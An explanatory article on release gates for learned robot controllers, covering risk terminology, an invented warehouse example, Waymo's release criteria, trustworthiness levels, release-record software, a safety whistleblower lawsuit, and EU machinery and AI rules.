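# Release gates and residual-risk statements for learned robot controllers

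## Learned robot controllers and the decision to deploy them

A robot controller is the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands. For decades engineers wrote it by hand. A learned controller, also called a policy, is a model trained to do this from recorded examples of a task or by trial and error. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it produces the right movements. Learned controllers now drive fixed arms, mobile manipulators (arms on moving bases) and humanoids.

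Before a robot with a learned controller is deployed, somebody has to decide whether, where, and under what limits it may operate. This decision point is called a release gate. The evidence is nearly always incomplete, because nobody can test every situation the robot will meet. Much of the terminology for this decision comes from machine safety and automated driving, where approval practice is better documented than in robotics.

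### Programmed and learned control

Suppose an engineer programs an arm to move a box from a conveyor to a shelf. The program sets the arm's positions and speeds, and instructs it to close the gripper, read the pressure sensor and stop if the reading falls below a set value. A reviewer can check each line against a written specification. She can work out from the program that the gripper will miss a box that arrives ten centimetres too far to the left. Reviewers can at least read the program, although programs have bugs and a large one can be too complex for anyone to check fully.

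The drawback of conventional robot control is its rigidity. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes most robots as pre-programmed or remotely operated for narrow, repetitive sequences. A company that automates the packing of online orders makes the same complaint in an account published by Physical Intelligence, a developer of robot models. It says that items, packaging and workflow vary too much for traditional automation, while a trained model improves with more data instead of more engineering hours. This is a customer's testimonial, but it explains why firms want learned control.

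Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which the AI laboratory Google DeepMind published in July 2026, is a present-day example of a learned robot controller. It is a vision-language-action (VLA) model. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) explains that developers make a VLA by taking a model already trained on images and text from the internet and training it further to output robot actions. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the inputs are a text instruction, camera images and numbers giving the robot's own position. The outputs are numbers that move the robot.

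Kadam and Parsa write a learned controller as π(A | o), a probability distribution over actions A given an observation o. The action is usually a "chunk", a short run of future commands that the model issues all at once. Many current models sample the chunk from this distribution, so the same scene can produce different movements on two runs. The observation behind a chunk also becomes outdated while the robot carries the chunk out. Models that compute at a few hertz have to control robots at tens of hertz. At three decisions a second, a person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers half a metre between decisions.

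A reviewer cannot check a learned controller by reading it line by line. Most recent VLA models have between three and seven billion parameters, and nobody can identify which of them make the arm slow down near a person. The behaviour comes from the training data, so a reviewer might examine that instead. Google DeepMind tested On-Device 2 on two robot platforms that its developers introduced only in the last phase of training. As the hours of data per task increased, the success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101 and from 24.4% to 75.6% on a platform made by Dexmate. Training data also affects what a demonstration shows. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reported that Google had trained the larger sister model specifically for every task in its launch video, so the video does not show how the model handles other tasks.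 But the data are often no easier to inspect than the weights. Kadam and Parsa found that a large share of papers describe their training data in incompatible units or give no quantity at all.

Failures are hard to predict from the inputs. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLA models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. One reason is that a policy can rely on cues unrelated to the correct action, a danger they describe for policies trained on long histories of observations. A controller that has learned to find a shelf by the yellow post beside it will fail when someone repaints the post, and no one looking at the camera images beforehand would know that the post mattered. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) also describes early mistakes in interpreting or planning a longer task that have no effect until the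 robot touches something several steps later.

### An invented warehouse

In an invented warehouse, 20 identical robots move totes, the plastic bins that hold stock, from shelves to a conveyor. A learned controller commands each robot's wheeled base, single arm and gripper. Each robot makes 400 transfers in an eight-hour shift and works 250 shifts a year, so the fleet makes 20 × 400 × 250 = 2,000,000 transfers a year.

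Staff walk the same aisles as the robots. A person is within the robot's reach in 2% of transfers, which gives 40,000 "exposed transfers" a year. The fleet runs for 20 × 8 × 250 = 40,000 robot-hours a year, so each robot makes on average one exposed transfer an hour. The most important event to avoid is a "harmful contact", which is contact with a person at a force above the permitted limit.

### The vocabulary of risk

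Safety engineers give several everyday words fixed meanings. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) collects the definitions for automated driving from the main standards, including ISO/IEC Guide 51, which sets the terms for safety standards generally, and IEC 61508, the parent standard for electronic safety systems. The definitions apply to robots with little change.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented warehouse |
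|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The moving arm |
| Harm | Physical injury; some parties also count damage to property | A broken wrist |
| Severity | How bad the harm is | A bruise or a fracture |
| Exposure | How often people are where the hazard can reach them | 40,000 exposed transfers a year |
| Risk | The combination of the probability of harm and its severity | How likely harmful contacts are, and what injuries they cause |
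| Residual risk | The risk that remains after protective measures | What is left with speed limits and stops in place |

If *p* is the chance of a harmful contact in one exposed transfer, the warehouse should expect 40,000 × *p* harmful contacts across its 40,000 exposed transfers a year. A chance of 1 in 4,000 would mean ten people struck too hard every year, with injuries that could be bruises or fractures depending on the severity of the contact.

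Salem and colleagues separate hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed sensor, from those caused by a system that performs as built but not well enough for the situation. With a learned controller, the second kind deserves at least as much attention, because the policy can swing the arm through the place where someone is standing even when the cameras, motors and computer all work perfectly.

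Protective measures also create risk. Salem and colleagues, following an earlier analysis by Fowler, note that a safety function can fail to act or act wrongly. In the warehouse, a scanner might miss a crouching person, or trigger a halt so abrupt that a tote flies out of the gripper. Both possibilities count toward the residual risk. Under the standards, this risk, which never reaches zero, must lie below a level that someone has declared acceptable.

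An approver reviews a specific *configuration*, which is the exact combination of model weights, software, robot body, tools, sensors and settings. The approver also reviews the *operational design domain* (ODD), a term from automated driving for the set of conditions under which the robot may operate. For the invented robots, the ODD might limit operation to totes up to 15 kilograms, level floors, normal lighting and trained staff.

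A *safety function* is a function that keeps risk down and whose failure would raise it, such as a speed limit or a protective stop. IEC 61508 defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety functions satisfactorily, under stated conditions and for a stated time. A learned model can behave well without having such a figure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, by Hansen and Xu, explains that Google DeepMind uses a separate reasoning model to plan tasks and hand the movement to a VLA. Parada reports that this reasoning model can notice a person coming too close and bring the robot to a safe stop. That is useful, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warned that the similar feature in the earlier version 1.5 "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". An approver who has no integrity figure for a stop has no basis for counting it as a reduction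 in risk.

The last term is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the warehouse, it would start with a claim about harmful contacts per year and support it with evidence such as measured stopping distances, trial records and the scanner's rating. Writing the argument out lets a sceptic ask which piece of evidence supports which claim.

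### A dropped tote and a struck person

Robot developers usually report a success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completed the task. Dropping a tote on the way to a conveyor is a task failure, but a trial in which the arm strikes a person and still delivers the tote is a safety failure that may well count as a success. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to evaluate and govern learned robots, criticizes completion rates for lumping safe success together with success by unsafe means. Kim and colleagues likewise warn against treating task success, or robustness in general, as direct evidence of safety.

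A controller can complete more transfers than another and still be less safe. Suppose the owner of the invented warehouse compares two controllers. The first completes 99% of transfers and never touches anyone. The second completes 99.9% but makes a harmful contact in 1 of every 4,000 exposed transfers.

| Invented controller | Success rate | Failed transfers a year | Harmful contacts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
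| First | 99% | 20,000 | 0 |
| Second | 99.9% | 2,000 | 10 |

The second controller is ten times better on the usual measure. Counting every harmful contact as a failed trial would hardly change this, since ten events in two million transfers lower the success rate by only 0.0005 percentage points. The average is the wrong measure because it includes all transfers, and in 98% of them there is nobody to hit.

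A low success rate does not necessarily mean a robot is unsafe. A robot with a success rate of 53.3% endangers no one if it fails by stopping short of the tote, and a robot that refuses every task would have a perfect safety record but be useless. Task failures can also become safety failures, as when a dropped tote lands on someone's foot. An approver therefore needs separate figures for task success and safety. Google DeepMind tracked collision rates when it evaluated On-Device 2 on particular robot bodies, but its model card contains only success rates, so a prospective buyer lacks the safety figures needed for the decision.

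### Who can hold a gate

Several parties can stop a deployment, and each knows about a different part of it. The model's developer can withhold the model, as Google DeepMind does now by distributing On-Device 2 only to selected testers. But the developer seldom knows the robot or the building it will work in. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* points out that Google makes the software and leaves the robots to partners such as Apptronik and Boston Dynamics. Google DeepMind tells people who want to try its models that it has not tested them on every make of robot and that users are responsible for safe use.

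The robot manufacturer knows the brakes, the joint limits and the forces the arm can exert. The integrator, which assembles the robot, gripper, sensors and software for a particular workplace, is often the first to see the complete configuration. The site operator, usually the employer, knows who walks down which aisle at shift change and can switch the robots off. The certifier, an independent body, checks a product against a standard. The regulator, a public authority, can attach conditions to a machine's use or forbid it.

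Holding a gate and setting its criteria are separate powers. Under a 2022 European regulation on automated driving, quoted by Salem and colleagues, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria for residual risk and must then convince an approval authority. This arrangement makes sense because the manufacturer knows the system best, but it is uncomfortable that the applicant helps set the standard it will be judged by. Robotics can concentrate these powers further, since a company that trains its own model, builds its own robot and runs it in its own warehouse may hold every private gate. Much then depends on who inside the company can refuse a release and what the law requires of the company.

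### Approval belongs to a configuration in a setting

The evidence does not support a single approval for a model that runs on many robots, though developers naturally want one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* ties every claim of trustworthiness to a particular configuration, body, environment and range of tasks, and treats evidence as unproven again after any material change. One reason is that the same command can have different physical consequences depending on the state of the world. An arm carrying a 15-kilogram tote takes longer to stop than an empty one, and a policy that was gentle with a soft gripper may not be gentle with a steel one.

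Existing evidence can be narrow. Google DeepMind evaluated On-Device 2 mainly on standing two-armed robots doing manipulation tasks, and excluded the risks of mobile platforms from that evaluation. The invented warehouse robot has one arm and wheels, so it would fall outside on both counts. The owner could adapt the model, and Parada reports that adapting it to a new two-armed body typically takes fewer than 200 examples. But if that training changes the weights, the controller in the warehouse is no longer the one the developer evaluated. Developers also release new models. On 10 November 2026, a little over three months after version 2, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a successor to the larger model in the family.

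Twenty identical machines doing the same work in the same aisles can share one approval. Some evidence, such as a scanner's rating, will also carry over to other sites. Deciding how much other evidence carries over takes judgement, and it would be expensive for the owner to repeat the whole approval process for every new gripper.

A change in the setting can invalidate an approval even when the robots and their model stay the same. Suppose the hypothetical warehouse moves its packing tables into the robots' aisles, so that a person is within reach in 20% of transfers instead of 2%. Exposed transfers rise from 40,000 to 400,000 a year. If the chance of a harmful contact in each one stays the same, the expected number of people hurt rises tenfold.

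## How a deployment approval gate works

An approval covers one configuration in one setting, so a gate starts with a written claim that names both. In the invented warehouse, the claim might be that version 1.0 of the controller can move totes of up to 15 kilograms in these aisles while staff are at work, on these 20 robots with this gripper and these scanners, and that harmful contacts will stay below an agreed rate. The claim must be specific enough that a test result could clearly contradict it, and "The robot is safe around people" is too vague for that.

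The approver then writes down the criteria and targets before anyone runs the tests. A criterion is what the testers will measure or check, and a target is the result they need to see. Suppose they measure a stopping distance of 31 centimetres for the arm. If nobody set a limit beforehand, somebody will find reasons to accept that distance, and would have done the same for 40 centimetres. If the recorded limit is 25 centimetres, the integrator has to fix the arm or argue openly for a different limit.

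The next step is the evidence file, which contains the hazard analysis, the test results (including the bad ones), the known faults and the assumptions behind each test. A reviewer who did not build the system checks the file for gaps. For example, the reviewer checks whether the team tested the same weights it wants to release and whether the totes were full. If someone left out eleven trials because of "operator error", the reviewer checks whether the video shows those errors.

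The decision belongs to a person or board with the authority to refuse. There are four usual outcomes.

| Outcome | When it fits | In the invented warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The evidence supports the whole claim | All 20 robots start work in the staffed aisles |
| Approve with restrictions | The evidence supports a narrower claim | The robots work only at night, when the aisles are empty |
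| Collect more evidence | The evidence could support either answer | Engineers repeat the stopping tests with full totes |
| Reject | The evidence contradicts the claim | The arm hit a test dummy too hard, and the developer must change the controller |

An approver can combine the middle two, for example by letting the robots work at night while engineers finish the tests required for daytime work.

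Finally, someone records the decision, the evidence behind it, the restrictions and any disagreement. An engineer who wants to replace the gripper a year later will need this record to see which parts of the approval depended on the old one.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has described its gate in unusual detail. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that the company applies to each candidate release. Everyone who wrote the paper works for Waymo, so it is the company's account of its own process, not an audit. The title comes from the industry's standards, which define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk.

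| Group | Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Whether engineers have found the causes of hazards, including foreseeable misuse, and reduced those above the risk target |
| | Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much damage it could do |
| | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its check, and how much risk the failed ones carry |
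| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | How the car handles conflicts that other road users start |
| | Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing, and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| | Rules of the road | Scores and rates of compliance with traffic law |
| | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, and riders of scooters and motorcycles |
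| Severe harm | High severity assessment | Coverage of foreseeable scenarios that could cause serious injury |
| | Conservative severity estimates | The worst harm that each software bug could plausibly cause |
| Open risks | Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", each with a deadline for resolving it |
| | Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, with the option of suspending the service |

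The grouping is meant to help the reader, and the criteria overlap. For instance, the review of vulnerable road users includes notable events from all the other criteria.

Several of the driving criteria compare the software with people. For collision avoidance testing, Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Testers run the software through groups of scenarios. In each group, it gains or loses points depending on whether it avoids more collisions than the model driver and whether the injuries would be lighter or worse. Each group has its own minimum passing score, so the software can't make up for poor handling of pedestrians with excellent handling of other cars.

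Predicted collision risk also uses a human benchmark, but it covers the whole deployment. Waymo combines collisions and near-collisions from testing and past operation with simulations of how those events could have turned out differently. Reviewers then compare the predicted rate with the human rate, and consider how much confidence the calculation deserves and whether the new release is worse than earlier ones. The owner of the hypothetical warehouse would struggle to copy this because public records cover many crashes by human drivers, but probably contain nothing comparable on how often warehouse workers bump into each other while carrying totes.

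Impeded progress is a safety concern because a car that stops in a fast lane can cause a crash. Waymo's reviewers include an estimate of how much such stops contribute to collisions. The criterion also guards against improving the other scores by making the car drive so cautiously that it hardly moves. Similarly, a warehouse robot that freezes whenever it detects a person might block a fire exit, and staff in a hurry might start reaching around it.

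Some criteria, which Favarò and colleagues call process-based, assess the engineering work as well as the car itself. For system safety, reviewers check whether engineers have completed the planned analyses and verified the resulting requirements. These checks can reveal a hazard that nobody examined, which good driving results would not. But a completed analysis can still be poor, so Waymo also has reviewers judge its breadth, depth and rigour.

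The evidence comes from tests of the candidate and from earlier releases whose behaviour is still relevant. Without the older data, a company would have to gather all its evidence from scratch for every release, as it does for its first robot. It is hard to decide which older data is still relevant because a retrained model can behave like its predecessor on most roads but differently at one kind of junction.

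Waymo first uses a new measure for information only and may later make it a formal criterion. Separate reviews check whether staff can operate the service and handle incidents. A large change, such as a new set of sensors, can trigger an additional review.

### Who decides at Waymo

Waymo divides responsibility among three tiers. At the lowest, each evaluation method has a specialist owner who keeps it rigorous and recommends its targets. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews those recommendations and drafts the targets for each planned release. The Safety Board, at the top, approves the targets with or without changes.

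The same people then judge the release. Each owner writes and presents a report on how the candidate performed. The committee considers all the reports together and drafts a recommendation. The board decides whether to deploy and how, including where the cars may drive and how many miles they may cover, and remains accountable for the decision.

Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation cycle. This is probably the easiest part of the process for a robot company to copy, because it requires no fleet or crash statistics. A small integrator could record its targets in a dated document with two signatures.

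Favarò and colleagues acknowledge three limits of the scheme. One is that they publish no numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators first need to settle which measures can be used to add up the remaining risk. The paper therefore shows that Waymo compares predicted collisions with a human benchmark, but not how much better than humans the software has to be. Another company could adopt all twelve criteria, set lax targets, and truthfully say it follows the same method.

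The second limit is that no criterion formally outranks another, though in practice some may count for more, especially the older and better-tested ones. Favarò and colleagues report that individual events have blocked entire deployments and restricted active ones, but they don't describe any of these cases.

Third, the board combines the twelve results by judgement. Favarò and colleagues say that a full numerical total of risks from such different sources "is not currently achievable". That seems right, since there is no obvious way to weigh a software vulnerability against a tenth of a collision per million miles. But two boards could therefore read the same twelve reports and reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake in arithmetic.

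### Fixed thresholds and overall judgement

Alternatively, a gate can require a release to meet every threshold. An important advantage is that other people can check the decision. If the limit on stopping distance is 25 centimetres and the arm needs 27, the release fails, even if the warehouse needs the robots urgently.

Teams can game such a gate by retesting until they pass, sometimes without meaning to. Suppose an unacceptable controller has a 10% chance of passing the tests by luck. If the team retrains it after each failure without making it any better, the chance that at least one of seven versions passes is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. If the evidence file contains only the last attempt, the approver sees a clean pass. The file therefore has to include every attempt, and the approver has to ask what changed between them.

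Strict thresholds can also reject good releases. Suppose a gate has twelve tests, and a controller good enough to pass them all still has a 5% chance of failing each one through bad luck. If the tests are independent, it passes all twelve with a probability of 0.95¹², or about 54%. Real tests overlap, so the true figure would probably be higher. Still, a gate that rejects nearly half of good releases will create strong pressure to loosen the thresholds.

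A threshold can also be wrong. The engineers who set the 25-centimetre limit may have assumed an empty arm, not one carrying a full tote. No threshold covers a hazard that nobody thought of. If a robot passes every test and then drags a loose cable across an aisle on the way back to its charger, a gate made only of thresholds would still approve it. A board using its judgement can block it, and Waymo's blocked deployments suggest that this sometimes happens.

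Approval by judgement usually goes wrong gradually. For example, a robot arm may take 27 centimetres to stop when the limit is 25. The board approves the release because everything else looks good, the staff have finished their training, and a customer is waiting. The next release needs 29 centimetres, which is only slightly worse than the last one. A few releases later, the board no longer applies the limit, although nobody decided to abandon it. Setting targets in advance makes this drift visible but does not prevent it at a gate like Waymo's, where one failing indicator seldom decides the outcome.

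For robots near people, it is probably better for the board to set hard limits on the few things most likely to injure someone, such as stopping distance and contact force, and to use judgement for the rest. The board may not approve a release that misses any hard limit, but it may refuse one that meets them all. If a limit turns out to be wrong, the board changes it before the next round of tests, through the same process that set it. The argument for this arrangement is based on how hard limits and judgement each fail. Waymo's paper does not report how often its board's judgements turned out to be right, and one would want that evidence before relying more on judgement.

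### Levels of trustworthiness

A gate can treat trust as a matter of degree. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels, T0 to T5, for how strong a claim the evidence about a robot can support. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | No claim at all, however impressive the demonstration |
| T1 | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within independent physical limits, under constant human supervision |
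| T2 | Selected skills, with monitoring of known faults and a person ready to take over in time |
| T3 | A complete task under validated conditions, including noticing when to stop or ask for help |
| T4 | Several tasks, with the robot handling a defined set of foreseeable failures without immediate human help |
| T5 | A claim that the operator keeps valid through a controlled process as models, tasks and conditions change |

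The survey's example of T3 is a warehouse robot that picks and places objects in validated workspaces, with validated loads and types of object. The invented robots do similar work, but that alone does not qualify them for T3. An assessor would have to examine five things: capability, safety and residual risk, the engineering of the whole system, the evidence, and how people govern the robot in use. The robot's level cannot be higher than the level supported for the weakest of these that matters for safety.

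Suppose the hypothetical robots complete 99.9% of their transfers, but their software does not monitor for known faults such as a blocked camera. T2 requires such monitoring, so the robots can reach T1 at most, and only if they have independent limits on speed, force and movement. T1 requires constant human supervision, which for 20 robots would cancel much of the saving from automation.

Under the proposed levels, strength in one area never compensates for a safety-critical weakness in another, whereas Waymo's board can weigh a weak result against the other evidence. The levels do not measure how clever or independent a robot is, so a robot with a very general model could remain at T1 or T2, while a simple industrial machine could support a T4 claim within tight, well-tested limits. Assessors can lower a level later, for example when monitoring fails or an incident remains unresolved.

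Nobody can run a gate on these levels yet. The survey offers them as a tool for analysis, explicitly not as a certification scheme, and leaves the numerical thresholds to future standards for each field. Without those thresholds, two assessors may disagree about which area is weakest and therefore assign different levels, since the weakest area sets the level. For now, the proposal is most useful as a list of questions, and as a reason to be suspicious when a supplier answers a question about monitoring with a success rate.

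### Release tickets

Even a careful decision loses much of its value if nobody can later reconstruct how it was made. *RoboLineage* (2026) presents open-source software for keeping the necessary records while a team repeatedly retrains a robot policy. It addresses the common problem of teams keeping evidence in scattered scripts and people's memories, then having to work out later which data produced which version and why they trusted a particular test.

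In RoboLineage, each release decision gets a "deployment ticket" with one of four recommendations: deploy, hold, roll back or collect more data. The ticket lists the supporting evidence, the risks that block release, any gaps in the evidence, the approvals required, and the earlier version to return to if necessary. It also gives the reason for the recommendation, so a team can tell whether a policy is on hold because the tests covered too little, which calls for more trials, or because it now fails at something its predecessor could do, which calls for a different model.

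These recommendations do not quite match the four outcomes of a gate. None of the recommendations means "approve with restrictions", so a team that wanted to allow only night work would have to write that limit elsewhere on the ticket. Rolling back also assumes there is an earlier version worth returning to.

The ticket is the last in a series of linked records. Before training starts, the software saves a fixed list of the trials in the dataset. It then uses hashes (short codes computed from a file, which change if the file changes) to link the trained model to that list, to the training command, and to the model's predecessor. When somebody corrects an entry, the software adds a new one and keeps the old. In a benchmark of 500 trials, the records averaged 68 kilobytes per trial, compared with about 73 megabytes for the raw recordings.

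An AI agent drafts the recommendation, and a human operator must confirm any deployment or rollback. The confirmation is only as reliable as the evidence the operator sees, and AI agents prepare much of that evidence. On the benchmark, the automated review matched the expert consensus on the outcome of 96.0% of trials, compared with a reference figure of 97.0% for agreement among human reviewers. The software also let four of the 194 trials that experts had rejected (2.1%) into the training set.

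Those are good results for choosing training data, but a safety gate needs much finer measurements. In the invented warehouse, the worse of two controllers made a harmful contact in 1 of every 4,000 exposed transfers. An automated reviewer with 96% accuracy would misjudge about 160 of 4,000 such trials, which would contain only one harmful contact on average. The benchmark tested judgements of task success, so accuracy at detecting contacts might be higher or lower. Even so, the warehouse owner would be wise to count contacts with force sensors and use the AI reviewer for other questions.

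There is also no direct evidence that the tickets improve decisions. *RoboLineage* reports tests of the automated review, the labour it saves and the choice of new training data, but acknowledges that it did not isolate the contribution of the tickets. They still seem clearly useful to an investigator, because they show who released which version and on what grounds.

### Independence and dissent

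The people who build a robot know the most about it and have the most reason to want it released. Waymo deals with this partly by having a separate team write its safety case. That team's leaders are certified safety experts, and its members neither developed nor ran the evaluation methods. The owners of the methods check that the team has described them correctly, and another reviewer then looks for bias. Favarò and colleagues say the separation helps people find reasons for doubt that an argument's own authors would miss.

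Waymo's safety case is unusual because it examines the company's whole method of approving releases, with one branch of argument for each of the twelve criteria. Each branch has to show that the criterion is reasonable and that the evaluation can demonstrate what it is meant to. A similar review in the invented warehouse would check whether the arm stopped within 25 centimetres, but also whether that limit is justified and whether stopping on the dry floor of a test hall is much evidence of how the arm would stop in a wet loading bay.

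All of these reviewers work for Waymo. This gives them access to details that an outsider might need months to understand, but it also ties them to the company whose release they are reviewing. External reviewers have fewer ties to the developer, although a firm that the developer chooses and pays still has some.

A reviewer also needs a way to object. Favarò and colleagues stress open communication and say that senior leaders can question the technical experts directly. They do not say what happens when an expert disagrees with the committee's recommendation, or whether the board would hear about it.

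A lawsuit against the humanoid robot developer Figure AI concerns this kind of disagreement. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), the company's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, filed a complaint in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that the company dismissed several of his concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, and that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

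In Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Gruendel says he warned the chief executive and the chief engineer that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash into a steel refrigerator door. He also says he prepared a safety roadmap for two prospective investors, and that the company "gutted" it in the same month it closed a large investment round. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports his claim that executives did this to speed up deployment and secure the money.

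Figure AI says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, that his allegations are false, and that it will discredit them in court. Gruendel says that when the company dismissed him, it cited a vague change in business direction. The case had not moved beyond allegation and denial when Robotics and Automation News covered it on 26 November 2025, and its current status is unconfirmed.

The allegations may turn out to be wrong, and a company is entitled to dismiss a safety lead who does the job badly. But a good record would help settle this kind of dispute whichever side is right. If a company keeps every version of its safety plan and records who approved each change and their reasons, a court can see whether somebody weakened the plan and why.

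The hypothetical warehouse could handle this with a simple rule. If the safety engineer objects to a release, she writes her objection in the file herself, and it goes to the decision-maker without passing through the project manager. The decision-maker may overrule her but must answer her in writing before the robots start work.

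## What law and safety standards require before deployment

A company can choose its own release criteria, but it must also meet legal requirements. European law lets manufacturers of most robots assess the machine themselves, sign a declaration and sell it, but a self-driving car needs an authority's approval first. Technical standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows the right ones can show much more easily that it has complied with the law.

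### The European Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. As of December 2026, the 2006 Machinery Directive still governs. Dealers may continue to sell robots after the Regulation takes effect if manufacturers placed them on the market under the Directive before that date.

Under the Regulation, the manufacturer works out how people will use the machine and could foreseeably misuse it, identifies the hazards, estimates the probability and severity of injury, and reduces the risk. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance, and puts the CE marking on the robot.

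The definition of machinery includes a machine that lacks only the software for its foreseen application, so a robot maker can't escape these duties by shipping the robot without its policy. A company that builds robots for its own warehouse also counts as a manufacturer. Machines designed for temporary research use in laboratories are exempt, but the exemption would not cover a pilot among working staff. It is less clear whether these duties apply to a company that supplies only a trained policy. Software sold separately can be a "safety component" only if its supplier designed or intended it to fulfil a safety function, and a policy that just moves totes doesn't obviously do that.

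Who checks the manufacturer's work depends on whether the product appears in Annex I of the Regulation, which has two parts. Any outside assessment is done by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for the job. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows one is presumed to have met the legal requirements the standard covers.

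| Category | Who assesses conformity | In the invented warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Not in Annex I | The manufacturer alone | The robot, if its learned controller only moves the base, arm and gripper |
| Annex I, Part B | The manufacturer alone if it follows harmonised standards covering every relevant requirement, otherwise a notified body | A separately sold scanner that detects people |
| Annex I, Part A | Always a notified body | A trained camera model that slows the arm near people, if its behaviour counts as "self-evolving" |

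A buyer can see from the robot whether a notified body took part, because the body's identification number follows the CE marking.

Part A covers systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. For a complete machine, the third-party assessment covers only those systems. The notified body would therefore examine the trained model that detects people, but the manufacturer could self-certify the one that moves the arm.

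This makes sense if the scanner and the stop limit the harm whatever the policy does, but much less sense if the manufacturer also relies on the policy to reduce risk. Suppose the risk assessment for the hypothetical robot assumes that the policy keeps the arm half a metre away from people. Keeping that distance is then a safety function under the Machinery Regulation, because it reduces a risk and its failure would increase that risk. The same robot with the same weights could therefore need assessment by a notified body or not, depending on what its manufacturer wrote in the risk assessment. This gives a manufacturer that wants to avoid outside assessment a reason not to claim that the policy reduces risk, which is fine as long as the remaining measures are sufficient without it.

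The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers both systems that keep learning in service and models that adapted their parameters only during training. Intertek sells assessments, so it benefits from this broad reading. The text gives some support for a narrower reading, because the rules on risk assessment refer to hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour over its lifecycle, and a model with frozen weights does not evolve in service.

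The dispute may matter less than it seems for devices that detect people, because a trained detector would probably need a notified body on either reading. Even on the narrow reading, a separately sold detector falls under Part B, where self-declaration depends on harmonised standards. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an account by a French occupational-risk body, reported in August that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the Regulation.

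Official standards and guidance for the Regulation have been slow to arrive. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which the Commission consults on these rules, recorded in draft minutes from April that the first list of harmonised standards was still to come. IBF Solutions, which sells CE-marking software and training, describes the available parts of the official guide as draft chapters that may still change.

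The Commission can also add a type of machine to Part A if the machine presents a serious inherent risk and, for example, no harmonised standards cover it or existing methods of risk assessment leave too much uncertainty. One could argue that learned controllers that work near people meet these conditions.

### How the Omnibus changed the overlap with the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its own requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, so a machine with an AI safety component was going to fall under two sets of rules. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed most of the overlap. According to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, the EU published it on 24 July 2026 and it took effect three days later.

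The Omnibus moves machinery to a different list in the AI Act, so most of the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, robustness and serious-incident reporting. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

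From January 2027, manufacturers may have to meet the Regulation's general safety requirements for about eighteen months before the detailed AI requirements apply. During that period they may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act, once these exist. EUROGIP notes that the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations without eliminating them, and that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

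It is doubtful that the new requirements will apply to the learned controller. The Omnibus changes the AI Act's definition of a safety component to exclude AI used solely for automation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A policy that swings a 15-kilogram tote through a staffed aisle would seem to meet the definition. But the AI Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if the product also needs a third-party assessment, and the hypothetical robot doesn't need one if its manufacturer can self-declare. On this reading, the AI requirements would again cover the trained people detector but not the trained controller. The Commission's future rules and guidance could settle the point differently.

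### ISO 10218 and industrial robots

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for manufacturers and one for integrators. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) explains that part 1 covers the robot's design and manufacture, while part 2 covers its integration into a particular application. ANSI's summary, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, notes that part 1 does not address the robot as a complete machine. The maker of a bare arm doesn't know which gripper it will carry or whether the corner of a tote will pass someone at head height, so the integrator has to find out.

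In IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Matthias Umbreit, who sits on the ISO robotics committee, explains that the 2025 revision divides robots into two classes. Class I covers very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and it has lighter requirements for the control system. Class II covers all other robots, which Umbreit expects to be the vast majority. A robot that lifts 15-kilogram totes almost certainly belongs in Class II.

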